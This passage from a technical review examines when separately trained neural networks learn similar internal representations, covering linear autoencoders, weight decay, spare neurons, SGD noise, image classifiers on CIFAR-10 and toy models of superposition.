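The simplest case has one input coordinate and one hidden unit, with encoder weight e and decoder weight w. Perfect reconstruction requires we = 1. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so e² and w² always change by the same amount, and their difference c keeps its starting value throughout training. At the optimum this gives

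e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2.

A balanced start (c = 0) leads to e² = 1, a start with c = 3 leads to e² = 3.30, and a start with c = −3 leads to e² = 0.30. All three networks reproduce the input perfectly.

With more hidden units, gradient flow preserves the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW, and the same formula applies to each of its eigenvalues. If two hidden units start with imbalances of 3 and −3, the trained network stretches one kept direction about 3.3 times as much as another. More data does not fix this, because the data determine only the best overall map WE. Shi and colleagues proved that two independent runs with random starting weights have a CKA below 1 with probability one. They also gave a bound, independent of the training sample, on the probability that CKA comes close to 1.

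Two common training choices remove this freedom. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. The total is then lowest only if the encoder scales each kept direction by a factor whose square is 1 − λ/variance. Tied weights force the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder, so the decoder would repeat any stretch in the encoder and spoil the reconstruction. For the autoencoder with variances 9, 4 and 1, the results are as follows.

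| Training | Coordinates kept | Squared scale of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, balanced start | First two | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient flow, imbalances 3 and −3 | First two | 3.30 and 0.30, along axes that depend on the run |
| Tied weights | First two | 1 and 1 |
| Weight decay, λ = 1 | First two | 0.89 and 0.75 |
| Weight decay, λ = 5 | First only | 0.44 and 0 |

In the last row, the penalty for representing the second coordinate is greater than the reduction in error, so the network leaves one of its units unused. Strong weight decay thus limits what a network represents, much as a narrower layer would.

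Weight decay still allows the hidden layer to rotate. Rotation doesn't change CKA, but it matters to anyone who studies individual units. Kunin proved that, with weight decay, the principal directions can be read from the decoder's singular vectors. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) instead penalises each hidden unit at a different rate. At the optimum, each unit then carries one principal direction, in order of variance, although ordinary training approaches this solution slowly.

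Shi and colleagues tested the theory by training linear autoencoders on samples of different sizes. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each size passed their tests of agreement on neighbours, distances and CKA, and none of 500 pairs passed in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, tied weights or very small starting weights, runs reliably agreed from 4,096 examples upwards. At those sizes, whichever training procedure was used, runs reliably agreed on which directions to keep. The CKA test was strict, with a tolerance of 0.01, so two runs could fail it and still be quite similar.

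The results were less clear-cut in image networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10. With weight decay and 250,000 images, distances in the studied layer agreed in all 96 pairs of runs. Without weight decay, neighbours still agreed in all 96 pairs, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not do so reliably. As with the four pictures earlier, a moderate stretch can change the distances without changing which images are neighbours.

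Umar and Laio's result also depends on the starting weights. Their formula for the similarity between networks trained on separate noisy samples assumes that these weights are small and that each network has a single output. The hidden layer then carries only one direction of the input, so two networks can't differ in how they stretch one direction relative to another. Umar and Laio found that similarity dips when the networks can only just fit every training example. This dip therefore comes from the networks learning different functions, and fixing the geometry would not remove it.

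### Removing the bottleneck

A network with spare units can also carry information that it never uses. Suppose the task is to report x₁ when the input is (x₁, x₂), two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. A single hidden unit can't carry x₂, because any trace of it would reach the output. With two units, one network can have hidden activity (x₁, 0) and another (x₁, 10x₂), as long as the second unit of the latter has zero output weight. The two networks compute the same function, but the CKA between their hidden activities is about 0.01.

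Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every optimal solution of two-layer linear networks without a bottleneck, meaning that the hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers. The general linear solutions include every pair of incoming weights W₁ and readout weights W₂ that fits the training data as well as possible. Braun and colleagues distinguish three classes within this set by what else the weights minimise.

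| Class of solution | Minimised, given the best fit | Do the data determine the geometry? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activity on the training inputs, plus readout weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | All weights | Yes |

A least-squares solution produces no output from input directions that never occurred in training. This hardly constrains the hidden layer, because the readout can cancel any irrelevant activity in it. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution whose hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities among these representations carry no information about the hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues call such representations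 task-agnostic.

The two minimum-norm classes don't allow this, because extra activity or extra weights would raise the cost without improving the fit. Each class therefore has a unique table of similarities among the training inputs. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. But the two classes minimise different costs, which generally lead to different geometries unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the hierarchy task, minimising activity and readout weights gives similarities that follow the hierarchy, while minimising all the weights mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the random input vectors.

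Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The accuracy depended more on the networks' class of solution than on whether they computed the same function. A task-agnostic network predicted others well because it also carried the irrelevant parts of the input. A high score may therefore mean only that the predicting network has discarded little of its input.

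### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues then looked for an advantage that could lead networks to learn task-specific representations. Better performance on new data can't be that advantage in these networks, because the error on any input depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers produce the same map. The networks with hidden activity (x₁, 0) and (x₁, 10x₂) make the same prediction for every input, so they have the same error on any test set.

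Requiring robustness to noisy inputs doesn't fix the hidden layer either, for the same reason. Random input noise of variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss. Minimising this term selects the least-squares solutions, which can still have different hidden layers.

Noise in the weights is different. If a readout weight varies at random, the resulting error grows with the activity of the hidden unit it reads. A disturbance of 0.1 in the weight that reads 10x₂ adds x₂ to the output, even though the weight was supposed to be zero. If the unit is silent, the same disturbance does nothing. Noise in the incoming weights, in turn, has a larger effect when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues found that the expected loss is, up to a constant,

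(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

where X contains the P training inputs. This is exactly the cost that defines the minimum-representation-norm solutions, so only networks with that task-specific geometry are the most robust to noise in their weights.

Braun and colleagues checked the argument on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. From eight trained networks, they built versions that gave the same outputs but had extra silent neurons, duplicated neurons or rescaled weights. Adding noise to the weights raised test error faster in all these versions than in the originals. Duplicated neurons were the least harmful, since their noise partly averages out. Adding noise to the inputs did extra damage only to networks they had altered along input directions absent from the training data.

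Most AI systems don't have constantly changing weights, so robustness to such noise is not an obvious reason for their representations to be similar. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect. They present this as a bias of some training methods rather than a general principle, and they do not analyse how training reaches a particular solution.

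### Two ways to solve the same puzzle

Nonlinear networks have more ways to solve a task. XOR is one of the simplest examples. The network must tell whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have different signs, and it needs at least two ReLU neurons to do so. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks from different random starting weights, and 296 solved the task almost perfectly. These networks' solutions fell into six types, which form two families.

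The most common network in one family calculates |x₂ − x₁| and classifies the signs as different when the result is large. The most common network in the other family calculates |x₁ + x₂| and classifies them as different when the result is small. In the first network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce identical hidden activity, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie far apart. In the second, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce identical hidden activity, and the other two inputs lie far apart. CKA between the two networks on these four inputs is 0.2.

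These networks have no spare neurons, so excess capacity can't explain the disagreement. The disagreement resembles that of the autoencoder with variances 9, 4 and 4, because XOR can be solved along either diagonal of the square of inputs and nothing in the task makes one better. Limiting the number of neurons forces a network to discard something but doesn't determine what. The two networks do compute different functions, though, since they give the same answers only on inputs such as the four in the puzzle.

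### How spare neurons widen the range

The silent, duplicated and rescaled neurons described earlier let a network change its geometry without changing its output for any input. Theiss and colleagues examined a much longer list of ways to do this, including groups of neurons whose effects cancel. They proved that all of them reduce to the same three operations, which are adding, duplicating and rescaling features. A feature here is one neuron's pattern of activity across the inputs.

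This simplifies the problem because the table of inner products between inputs is a sum with one term for each neuron. If vⱼ lists the activity of neuron j across the inputs, the table is

HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Some terms come from features that the function requires. The others are auxiliary, because their total effect on the output is zero or other neurons compensate for it. Rescaling can give any term any size above zero. In the XOR example, Theiss and colleagues took a network from the first family and added one silent neuron that copied a feature from the second. When they duplicated and enlarged this feature, it dominated the geometry, but the network still computed exactly the same function.

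This explains why the range of possible geometries grows with width. Theiss and colleagues scored geometries by their similarity to a fixed reference, such as a brain recording, and proved that the range of scores widens with every added neuron until it reaches a maximum. That maximum depends on the activation function, the test inputs and the reference, but not on what the network computes.

For P inputs in general position, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare neurons are enough, which is five for four inputs and 4,949 for a hundred. A real network tested on thousands of images may therefore be unable to reach the extremes, although the XOR example shows that a few neurons can already change a great deal.

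A minimum-norm rule removes most of this freedom. Suppose training reaches the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those of a given width that compute the same function and are related by the three operations. Neurons that contribute nothing overall disappear from the geometry, because their weights would increase the sum without changing the function. Each remaining feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. More than one geometry may still be possible, because a ReLU neuron active on one side of a boundary can sometimes split its contribution with a neuron active on the other side. Theiss and colleagues exclude this by requiring the vectors that describe the features' incoming weights and combined effects on the output to be linearly independent in a particular sense. When this condition holds, only one geometry remains, whatever the width.

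All six types of XOR solution meet the condition, so keeping the weights small restores a single geometry within each type. It doesn't determine which of the two families a solution belongs to, because reflecting the square of inputs and reversing the sign of the output turns one family into the other without changing the size of any weight. Penalizing large weights therefore removes the freedom to implement a given function in different ways, but the network can still learn different functions that fit the training data equally well.

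### Harder tasks and bigger networks

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that harder problems have fewer solutions, so systems that solve them should resemble one another more. They call this the contravariance principle. The task-generality pressure that Huh and colleagues describe is closely related.

Theiss and colleagues object that networks have grown along with their tasks, an objection that rests on these results about spare neurons. A harder task requires a network to have more features but does not limit what its other neurons do. Suppose a simple task requires 10 neurons and the network has 20. If a harder task requires 1,000 neurons and the network has grown to 2,000, the number of spare neurons has risen from 10 to 1,000. The range of possible geometries need not narrow, so task difficulty alone cannot explain why representations converge.

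This means that the difficulty of a task doesn't by itself imply that networks that solve it will have similar representations. Large models trained on hard tasks could still end up alike, because training may never reach many of the possible solutions. If training strongly favours small weights, a harder task could increase agreement, since more of the geometry would come from features that the task requires. Whether the models agree depends on what training does with the spare neurons.

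### How noisy training can bring networks together

One effect of training could make networks agree without either a bottleneck or an explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basis of most neural network training, estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples and then takes a step of finite size. On average, with a step size η, it behaves approximately like gradient flow on a modified loss,

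L + (η/4) · E‖∇ℓ_B‖²,

where L is the ordinary loss and ∇ℓ_B is the slope on one batch. The additional term is small when individual batches exert only a weak pull on the weights.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, give a simple example. Two weights, a and b, must multiply to 1 so that the network reproduces its input, but the training targets contain random noise. Every point on the curve ab = 1 has the same loss, and gradient flow would stop wherever it first reached the curve. The noise in the targets, however, still produces a slope for each example, and the average squared slope is

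4(a² + b²) = 4(a² + 1/a²).

This is 36.4 when a = 3 but 8 when a = 1 or −1. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve and then drifted along it to one of those two points. In the end, the starting weights affected only the sign of a.

In the version with many dimensions, if the target noise is equally strong in every direction, the extra term has the same form as the penalty from noisy weights in Braun and colleagues' network. It adds the size of the hidden activity to the size of the readout weights. Noisy training can thus act like a penalty on these sizes, even when the loss contains no such penalty.

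Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, extended this mechanism to deep linear networks that sit between fixed layers. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and surrounding layers, and their input data can differ by an invertible linear transformation. If both networks minimise the modified loss in the limit of very small steps, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. Almost no minima of the ordinary loss have this property.

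The proof relies on the fact that multiplying one layer by a matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged but alters the slopes. At the minimum of the extra term, the pattern of hidden activity must be proportional to the pattern of error signals sent back to that layer. This condition and the requirement that the network compute the best map together determine the hidden layer up to rotation and scale. The fixed layers and the two forms of the input cancel out of the equations.

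In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) tested the prediction on pairs of six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed versions of MNIST. All pairs of layers became aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with the nonlinear tanh activation.

Ziyin and Chuang argue that none of the three pressures proposed by Huh and colleagues causes this agreement. Their mechanism needs only one task and networks wide enough to compute the target map. They rule out simplicity because all the solutions compute the same function. This assumes that simplicity is a property of the function. If it can also mean a more efficient way of implementing the function, their mechanism looks like an example of the simplicity pressure.

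### When the match breaks down

The mechanism depends on conditions that ordinary training often violates. Weight decay is the most surprising violation, because it restores agreement in the linear autoencoder. Its effect differs because both autoencoder runs received the same kind of data in the same form, while Ziyin and Chuang allow the two networks to see the data in different forms.

Suppose two-layer networks A and B must both recover the original input, but one coordinate of B's input has been enlarged 16 times. Weight decay spreads the correction evenly across B's layers, so each divides the coordinate by 4, and in the hidden layer it is still 4 times as large as in A. The gradient-noise term alone would make B's first layer divide it by 16, matching A. Ziyin and colleagues show that when both act, the solution lies between these two. Weight decay can therefore make networks with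 the same inputs represent them more alike, yet preserve differences between networks that receive the same content in different forms, as vision and language models do.

Ziyin and Chuang list several other causes of failure:

- Pure gradient flow preserves the imbalance of the starting weights.
- Linear transformations of the labels, unlike those of the inputs, change the hidden geometry, though no experiment had confirmed this prediction when they wrote.
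- Training may stall at a saddle point, where a network has learned only some of the target's directions.
- Each network's data may contain features that the other's data lack.
- The matching solution may lie where the loss curves so steeply that SGD cannot settle there with its step size.

The proof requires the noise in the targets to be independent of the input, and Arditi and colleagues found that uneven noise changes the geometry. If the noise has 16 times the variance in one direction as in another, the first layer stretches the noisier direction twice as much. Networks can then share a geometry that partly reflects noise in their targets. Arditi and colleagues also found a different solution when they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, even though the networks could still represent the same functions.

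Without noise in the labels, the mechanism may not affect where training ends. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that SGD then reaches the same solution as gradient flow. When a network fits every example exactly, the slope for each example is zero, so the extra term is zero at every such solution and can't favour any of them. It may still have moved the weights earlier in training. Limited capacity could therefore increase agreement indirectly. If a network can't fit all the noise in its data, its slopes stay noisy and can push it towards a common geometry, while a network that fits every example may stop at the first exact fit it reaches.

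The proofs find the minima of the modified loss, which is an approximate objective, but they don't show that SGD converges to those minima. Results from the image networks of Shi and colleagues are a reason for caution here. When they trained the last layers without weight decay by a method close to gradient flow, imbalance between the layers added 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations to the disagreement about distances. Momentum, a common technique that carries over part of each previous step, added about five times as much. So the finite steps of a practical optimiser can also increase the disagreement between networks.

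### Limited room and the cost of using it

In the autoencoder with variances 9, 4 and 1, the number of hidden units determines which directions the network keeps, while the starting weights or a penalty determine how far it stretches them. This supports compression as an explanation for what information models keep, as long as the data contain a clear gap between what is worth keeping and what is not. It gives much less support to claims about geometry. Narrowing a bottleneck without a penalty on the weights should make networks more alike by CCA, but not necessarily by CKA or in the distances they put between inputs.

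In wider networks, a penalty on weights or activity can have some of the same effect as a limit on units. The network that reports x₁ can exclude x₂ either because it has only one hidden unit or because carrying x₂ would require additional weights or activity, which the penalty discourages. Large models could therefore agree for a reason similar to compression even though they have units to spare, which fits the simplicity pressure of Huh and colleagues better than their capacity hypothesis. An experiment that varies width and weight decay separately could distinguish the two explanations. If the shortage of units is responsible, agreement should fall as the layer widens, whatever the penalty. If the penalty is responsible, agreement should persist in wide layers and fall when the penalty is removed, unless noise from training has the same effect.

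## Image classifiers: memorising, generalising and growing wider

Researchers can't write down every best solution for a full-sized image classifier, as they can for a small linear network. But training one takes little enough compute that they can train many, with different widths, amounts of data and even wrong labels. They have been comparing the resulting networks since 2018, mostly on CIFAR-10.

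### Two ways to reach zero training loss

A large classifier can fit CIFAR-10 even when the labels are shuffled, so that a photograph of a frog may be labelled a truck. No rule connects the shuffled labels to the images, so the network has to memorise them and can only guess on new images. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used this to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on the true labels and five on the same set of shuffled labels. All ten had the same eleven convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and all reached near-zero training loss.

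Morcos and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer with a weighted form of CCA. They had noticed that many of the directions CCA finds go on changing long after a network's accuracy has levelled off, while directions that settle early stay put. Plain CCA counts all of these equally. The weighted version gives each correlation ρᵢ a weight αᵢ that reflects how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. The weights add up to 1, and the distance between two layers is

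d = 1 − (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …),

which is zero for a perfect match.

| Compared at | Two generalising networks | Two memorising networks |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Similar | Equally similar |
| Later layers | More similar, but far from identical | As different as a memorising and a generalising network |
| Output, training images | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |
| Output, test images | Similar | Not similar |

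Morcos and colleagues suggest that early layers match because any network that works with photographs needs to detect simple features such as edges, whatever labels it learns to predict. In support of this, Kornblith and colleagues later found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 developed similar early layers, which were much less similar to those of untrained networks.

The later layers are more informative about capacity. Both groups of networks had the same architecture and fit every label on the same training images. They differed only in whether the labels depended on what the images showed. In these layers, the generalising networks agreed with each other more than the memorising ones did, so fitting every label was not enough to produce shared representations, but it did not prevent them either.

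This result is hard to explain with a simple compression account. A list of 50,000 shuffled labels takes about 166,000 bits (3.3 bits per image) and can't be made much shorter. The true labels largely follow from the contents of the pictures, so a general rule can replace most of the list. The memorising networks therefore had to store more and had less spare capacity, yet they agreed less. The result is consistent with the more careful version of the account, which predicts agreement only where some details clearly matter more than others, because no shuffled label matters more than another. But neither group had to leave out any labels, so the experiment does not show what happens when networks can't fit them all.

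To study the range between true and random labels, Umar and Laio trained pairs of image classifiers on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10, each containing from 100 images up to half the training set, and replaced some of the labels at random. The more labels they replaced, the less the two networks' last hidden layers matched in which images were neighbours, whether or not the networks could fit every example. Each network in a pair had its own images and its own wrong labels, so some difference was to be expected. Morcos and colleagues' memorising networks differed even though they had memorised the same thing.

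### Close outputs, different representations

The memorising networks produced nearly the same outputs on the training images from quite different later layers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* explains how this is possible for the layer that feeds the output. Let f(x) be the representation of an image x in that layer, with M numbers, and let g(y) be the vector of weights for label y. The probability that the model gives to the label is

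p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′.

If two models give every label the same probability for every input, then the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) is also the same in both, where y₀ is a fixed reference label. This logarithm equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If M of the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, this gives M linear equations for the M numbers in the representation f(x). Each model's representation is then an invertible linear function of the other's, so CCA between them is 1, although CKA may be lower.

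The argument holds only if there are more labels than dimensions. Morcos and colleagues' networks had 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and only ten labels. Ten labels provide at most nine independent equations, so networks with identical outputs could still differ along most directions in that layer. A bottleneck just before the output can therefore help make networks' representations more alike by removing the directions that the outputs do not determine.

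But separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and the paper proves that closely matching outputs do not guarantee linearly related representations. It measures the gap between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The proof starts with a model whose image representations form one cluster per label and constructs a second model by rearranging the clusters. It then lengthens the weight vectors g(y) in both models, which makes them more confident. In a simulation, as the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while CCA stayed at about 0.001. So two classifiers can get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have representations that no linear map relates.

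This happens because very unlikely labels barely affect the loss. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, model A gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, while model B reverses these probabilities. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but it changes the log-ratio of ship to truck from +6.9 to −6.9, and the log-ratios determine the position of the cat's representation.

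The paper also defines a stricter distance between outputs, which compares the log-probabilities of all the labels, including the unlikely ones. When this distance is small enough, the models' representations must be similar. The distance between the trained CIFAR-10 models was too large for this guarantee to apply.

As a classifier approaches zero training loss, more labels become too unlikely to matter, and the loss constrains the representation less. A model that lacks the capacity to fit everything has to spread its probability over several plausible labels, and getting those probabilities right constrains the representation more tightly. Imperfect fit might therefore increase agreement between models, which would favour the compression account. This is an inference from the theorem and would need a test.

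### Wider networks agree more

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at thirteen widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard width, on the same images. The last convolutional layer ranged from 128 to 3,584 filters. The average distance between networks of the same width fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest to 0.28 in the widest. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the increase in similarity came from training.

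The narrowest networks were the least alike, but they should have been the most alike if limited capacity made networks similar. The standard-width network could already memorise 50,000 shuffled labels, so the wider ones had far more capacity than they needed to fit the data.

Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect with CKA. As they widened their networks, CKA between separately trained copies approached 1, and early layers levelled off at smaller widths than later ones. The confirmation was useful because weighted CCA is a fairly crude measure. It matched only 11.1% of layers correctly in the test where CKA matched almost all of them.

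*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that similarity scores such as CKA rise with width even between unrelated representations. For two layers of pure noise with p units each, tested on n images, CKA averages about p/(n + p). With 10,000 images, that is 0.09 for 1,000 units and 0.5 for 10,000 units. A convolutional layer can easily have more units than there are test images, because it applies each filter at many positions. The inflation is smaller in real layers, which are far from pure noise, but it could account for part of the rise in CKA. Morcos and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each filter's output over its positions and comparing 128 randomly chosen filters at every width.

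Better fit is harder to rule out. Across pairs of networks, test accuracy and distance had a correlation of −0.96, so networks that agreed more also tended to be more accurate. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without a test set. For the question of capacity, though, the correlation is a problem because it makes the effects of width and fit hard to separate.

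A second possibility is that wide networks average out their own randomness. Each entry in a layer's table of inner products is a sum over units. If the units start as independent random draws, the relative error of that sum shrinks with the square root of their number, so a layer 28 times as wide has about a fifth of the random variation. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) reviews the theory of the infinite-width limit, in which these tables and similar ones for the gradients describe the whole course of training. In one version of the limit, called lazy, the tables don't change during training. That version doesn't fit these experiments, because trained networks were far more alike than untrained ones. In other versions the tables do change, but they should change in nearly the same way in two very wide networks trained on the same data.

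Averaging of this kind would make wide networks converge even on a mediocre solution. It requires neither limited capacity nor a best representation for large networks to learn. The width experiments are therefore weaker evidence for Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis than they first appear.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* reports a more controlled experiment, in which networks classified points in a plane by their angle. Every network had a final representation of two units, and only the three layers before it varied in width, from 16 to 256 units. The experiment trained twenty networks at each width and compared those with an accuracy above 90%. As the earlier layers widened, the final representations became more alike, and their similarity varied less from pair to pair. Because the final representation stayed the same size, the increase in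 similarity came from more capacity to compute it, not from less room to hold it. The networks above the threshold could still differ in accuracy, so better fit may explain part of the result.

Learning rate matters as well as width. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and learning rates (the size of each training step), the networks fell into five clusters according to learning rate. All had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy. Networks with the same capacity and data, and a similar fit, can therefore differ because of how they were trained.

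### Networks too large for their data

Agreement does not keep rising everywhere. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets, deep image networks with shortcuts that let activity skip layers. They varied the depth up to 164 layers on CIFAR-10 and the width up to ten times the standard. In the largest networks, a long run of consecutive layers, which they call a block, had nearly identical representations. Simple classifiers trained on successive layers hardly improved within the block, and deleting some of its layers barely reduced the network's accuracy.

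Every large network had a block, but the layers inside it were highly dissimilar across runs, while those outside it were reasonably similar. Smaller networks had no block, and their layers matched across runs much as they did within a single network.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the block depended on the network's absolute size or on its size relative to the training data. When they kept the architecture fixed and cut the training set, the block appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had not shown it before. With CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, it appeared only in deeper networks. So the block depends on how much capacity the network has beyond what its data and task require.

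This resembles what the compression account predicts for spare capacity, and a better fit to the data cannot explain it. On CIFAR-10, a 38-layer network had no block and 95.1% accuracy at twice the standard width, compared with a block and 95.7% accuracy at ten times the standard width. The strong link between agreement and accuracy that Morcos and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold for every layer of every network.

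### Blue backgrounds and white backgrounds

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images that produced far stronger activity in these layers than the rest, often by orders of magnitude. These images had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. A plain blue square strongly activated the first network but not the second, and a plain white square did the opposite. Leaving the most dominant 10% of images out of the analysis made the block disappear in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

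Background colour is a real property of the photographs, but which colour a network amplifies is arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to both the starting weights and the batches of images the network happened to receive. The block formed early in training, but the images that dominated it kept changing until much later.

Two networks can have a very low CKA and still keep nearly the same information, because CKA gives far more weight to directions with a large variance. Suppose two networks represent 100 uncorrelated properties identically, each with variance 1. Each network also has one extra direction, in which 1% of the images have the value 100 and the rest have 0, but the 1% is a different set in each network. The extra direction has a variance of 99, and CKA between the networks is about 0.01. Plain CCA is still 0.99, and most images keep nearly all their nearest neighbours.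 Real blocks may involve larger differences than this.

The block also depends on how the network is trained. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever a single direction accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The penalty removed the block without reducing accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block, as did starting from a network already trained on other data. A method called Shake-Shake, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network, removed the block at every size they tried. The penalty, the pretrained start and Shake-Shake also made separate runs more alike.

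Ordinary weight decay did not have this effect, although it is enough to determine the geometry in linear autoencoders. Nguyen and colleagues trained their standard networks with weight decay, and the blocks still appeared. One likely reason is that these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity and so weakens the link between small weights and small activity. The blocks suggest that ordinary training sometimes produces different geometries from the wide range that Theiss and colleagues proved spare width allows. They also suggest that a penalty must act on the activity itself to prevent this.

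### What narrow networks learn that wide ones don't

If the water-filling rule applied to width, a wide network would contain whatever a narrow one has learned. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) tested a similar prediction in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* They trained two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and a small language model on MNLI, a text classification task, each at full width and at several reduced widths. They then used linear regression to predict each unit's activity in one network's last hidden layer from the activity in another's.

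To make the comparison fair, they joined many narrow networks until the group had at least as many parameters as the wide one. At an eighth of the width, this takes roughly 64 networks, because parameters grow with about the square of the width. As a baseline, they measured how well one wide network predicted another. Groups of half-width networks came close to this baseline. Groups of much narrower networks fell clearly short, and the shortfall grew as the networks got narrower. There was no such shortfall before training.

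In the reverse comparison, a wide network also could not fully predict the activity of sufficiently narrow ones, so the representations are not simply nested. The part of the wide network's activity that the narrow ones could not reproduce was essential to its higher accuracy, but the part of the narrow networks' activity that the wide one could not reproduce added nothing useful. The water-filling picture may therefore hold for information that helps with the task. The activity found only in narrow networks looks more like a by-product of fitting a solution into too few units.

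This also suggests why narrow networks agree less with one another. If a shortage of units forces each network into makeshift solutions, those solutions will differ between runs. A shortage of units would then make networks less alike, the opposite of what a shortage of bits should do under the compression account.

### Does agreement rise and then fall?

With the training data fixed, the evidence for a rise in similarity is good. Morcos and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues and the experiment with points in a plane each found it with a different measure. The evidence for a later fall is narrower. It comes from particular layers of very large ResNets and rests on CKA, and changes to training can remove the fall. Kornblith and colleagues used the same measure on the same kind of images and saw no fall, but their networks were much shallower and may not have been large enough, relative to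 their data, to develop a block.

The dip in agreement that Umar and Laio found comes from fitting different noise, so the finding can't be extended to networks of different widths that share a training set. In their linear model, two copies trained on the same sample from very small starting weights would learn the same function whatever the sample size, so the dip would vanish.

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to varying width and data separately, by training networks of several widths on training sets of several sizes. Across this grid, they recorded whether a block appeared inside each network, but not how closely separate runs agreed. Measuring agreement between runs across the same grid, at matched training loss and with CCA and neighbour overlap as well as CKA, would show whether spare capacity changes what information the networks encode about the images or only how strongly they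 respond to a few images.

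## Toy networks with more features than neurons

Researchers choose the features in a toy network themselves, so they can check directly whether two such networks dropped the same ones. They can't do this with image classifiers, because nobody has a full list of the features that a classifier stores. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, built the standard toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network resembles the linear autoencoders described earlier, except that its inputs are mostly zeros and its output passes through a ReLU. These two changes let it store more features than it has hidden units.

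### Sparse features and a narrow layer

Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a picture. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m hidden units and rebuilds it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for feature i. Training minimises

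L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

summed over features and inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of errors on feature i.

Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features of unequal importance and two hidden units. When the features were dense (rarely zero), the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest, much as a linear autoencoder would. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, at the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition causes interference, because the directions are no longer all perpendicular and one active feature can make others look slightly active.

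A linear network never finds this price worth paying. Its loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. Storing a feature lowers the first sum, but any overlap between directions raises the second. The ReLU makes half of that overlap harmless. If one feature is active and its partner points the opposite way, the partner's output would be negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. Errors arise only when both are active at once, and with sparse features that is rare.

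### Kept, shared or dropped

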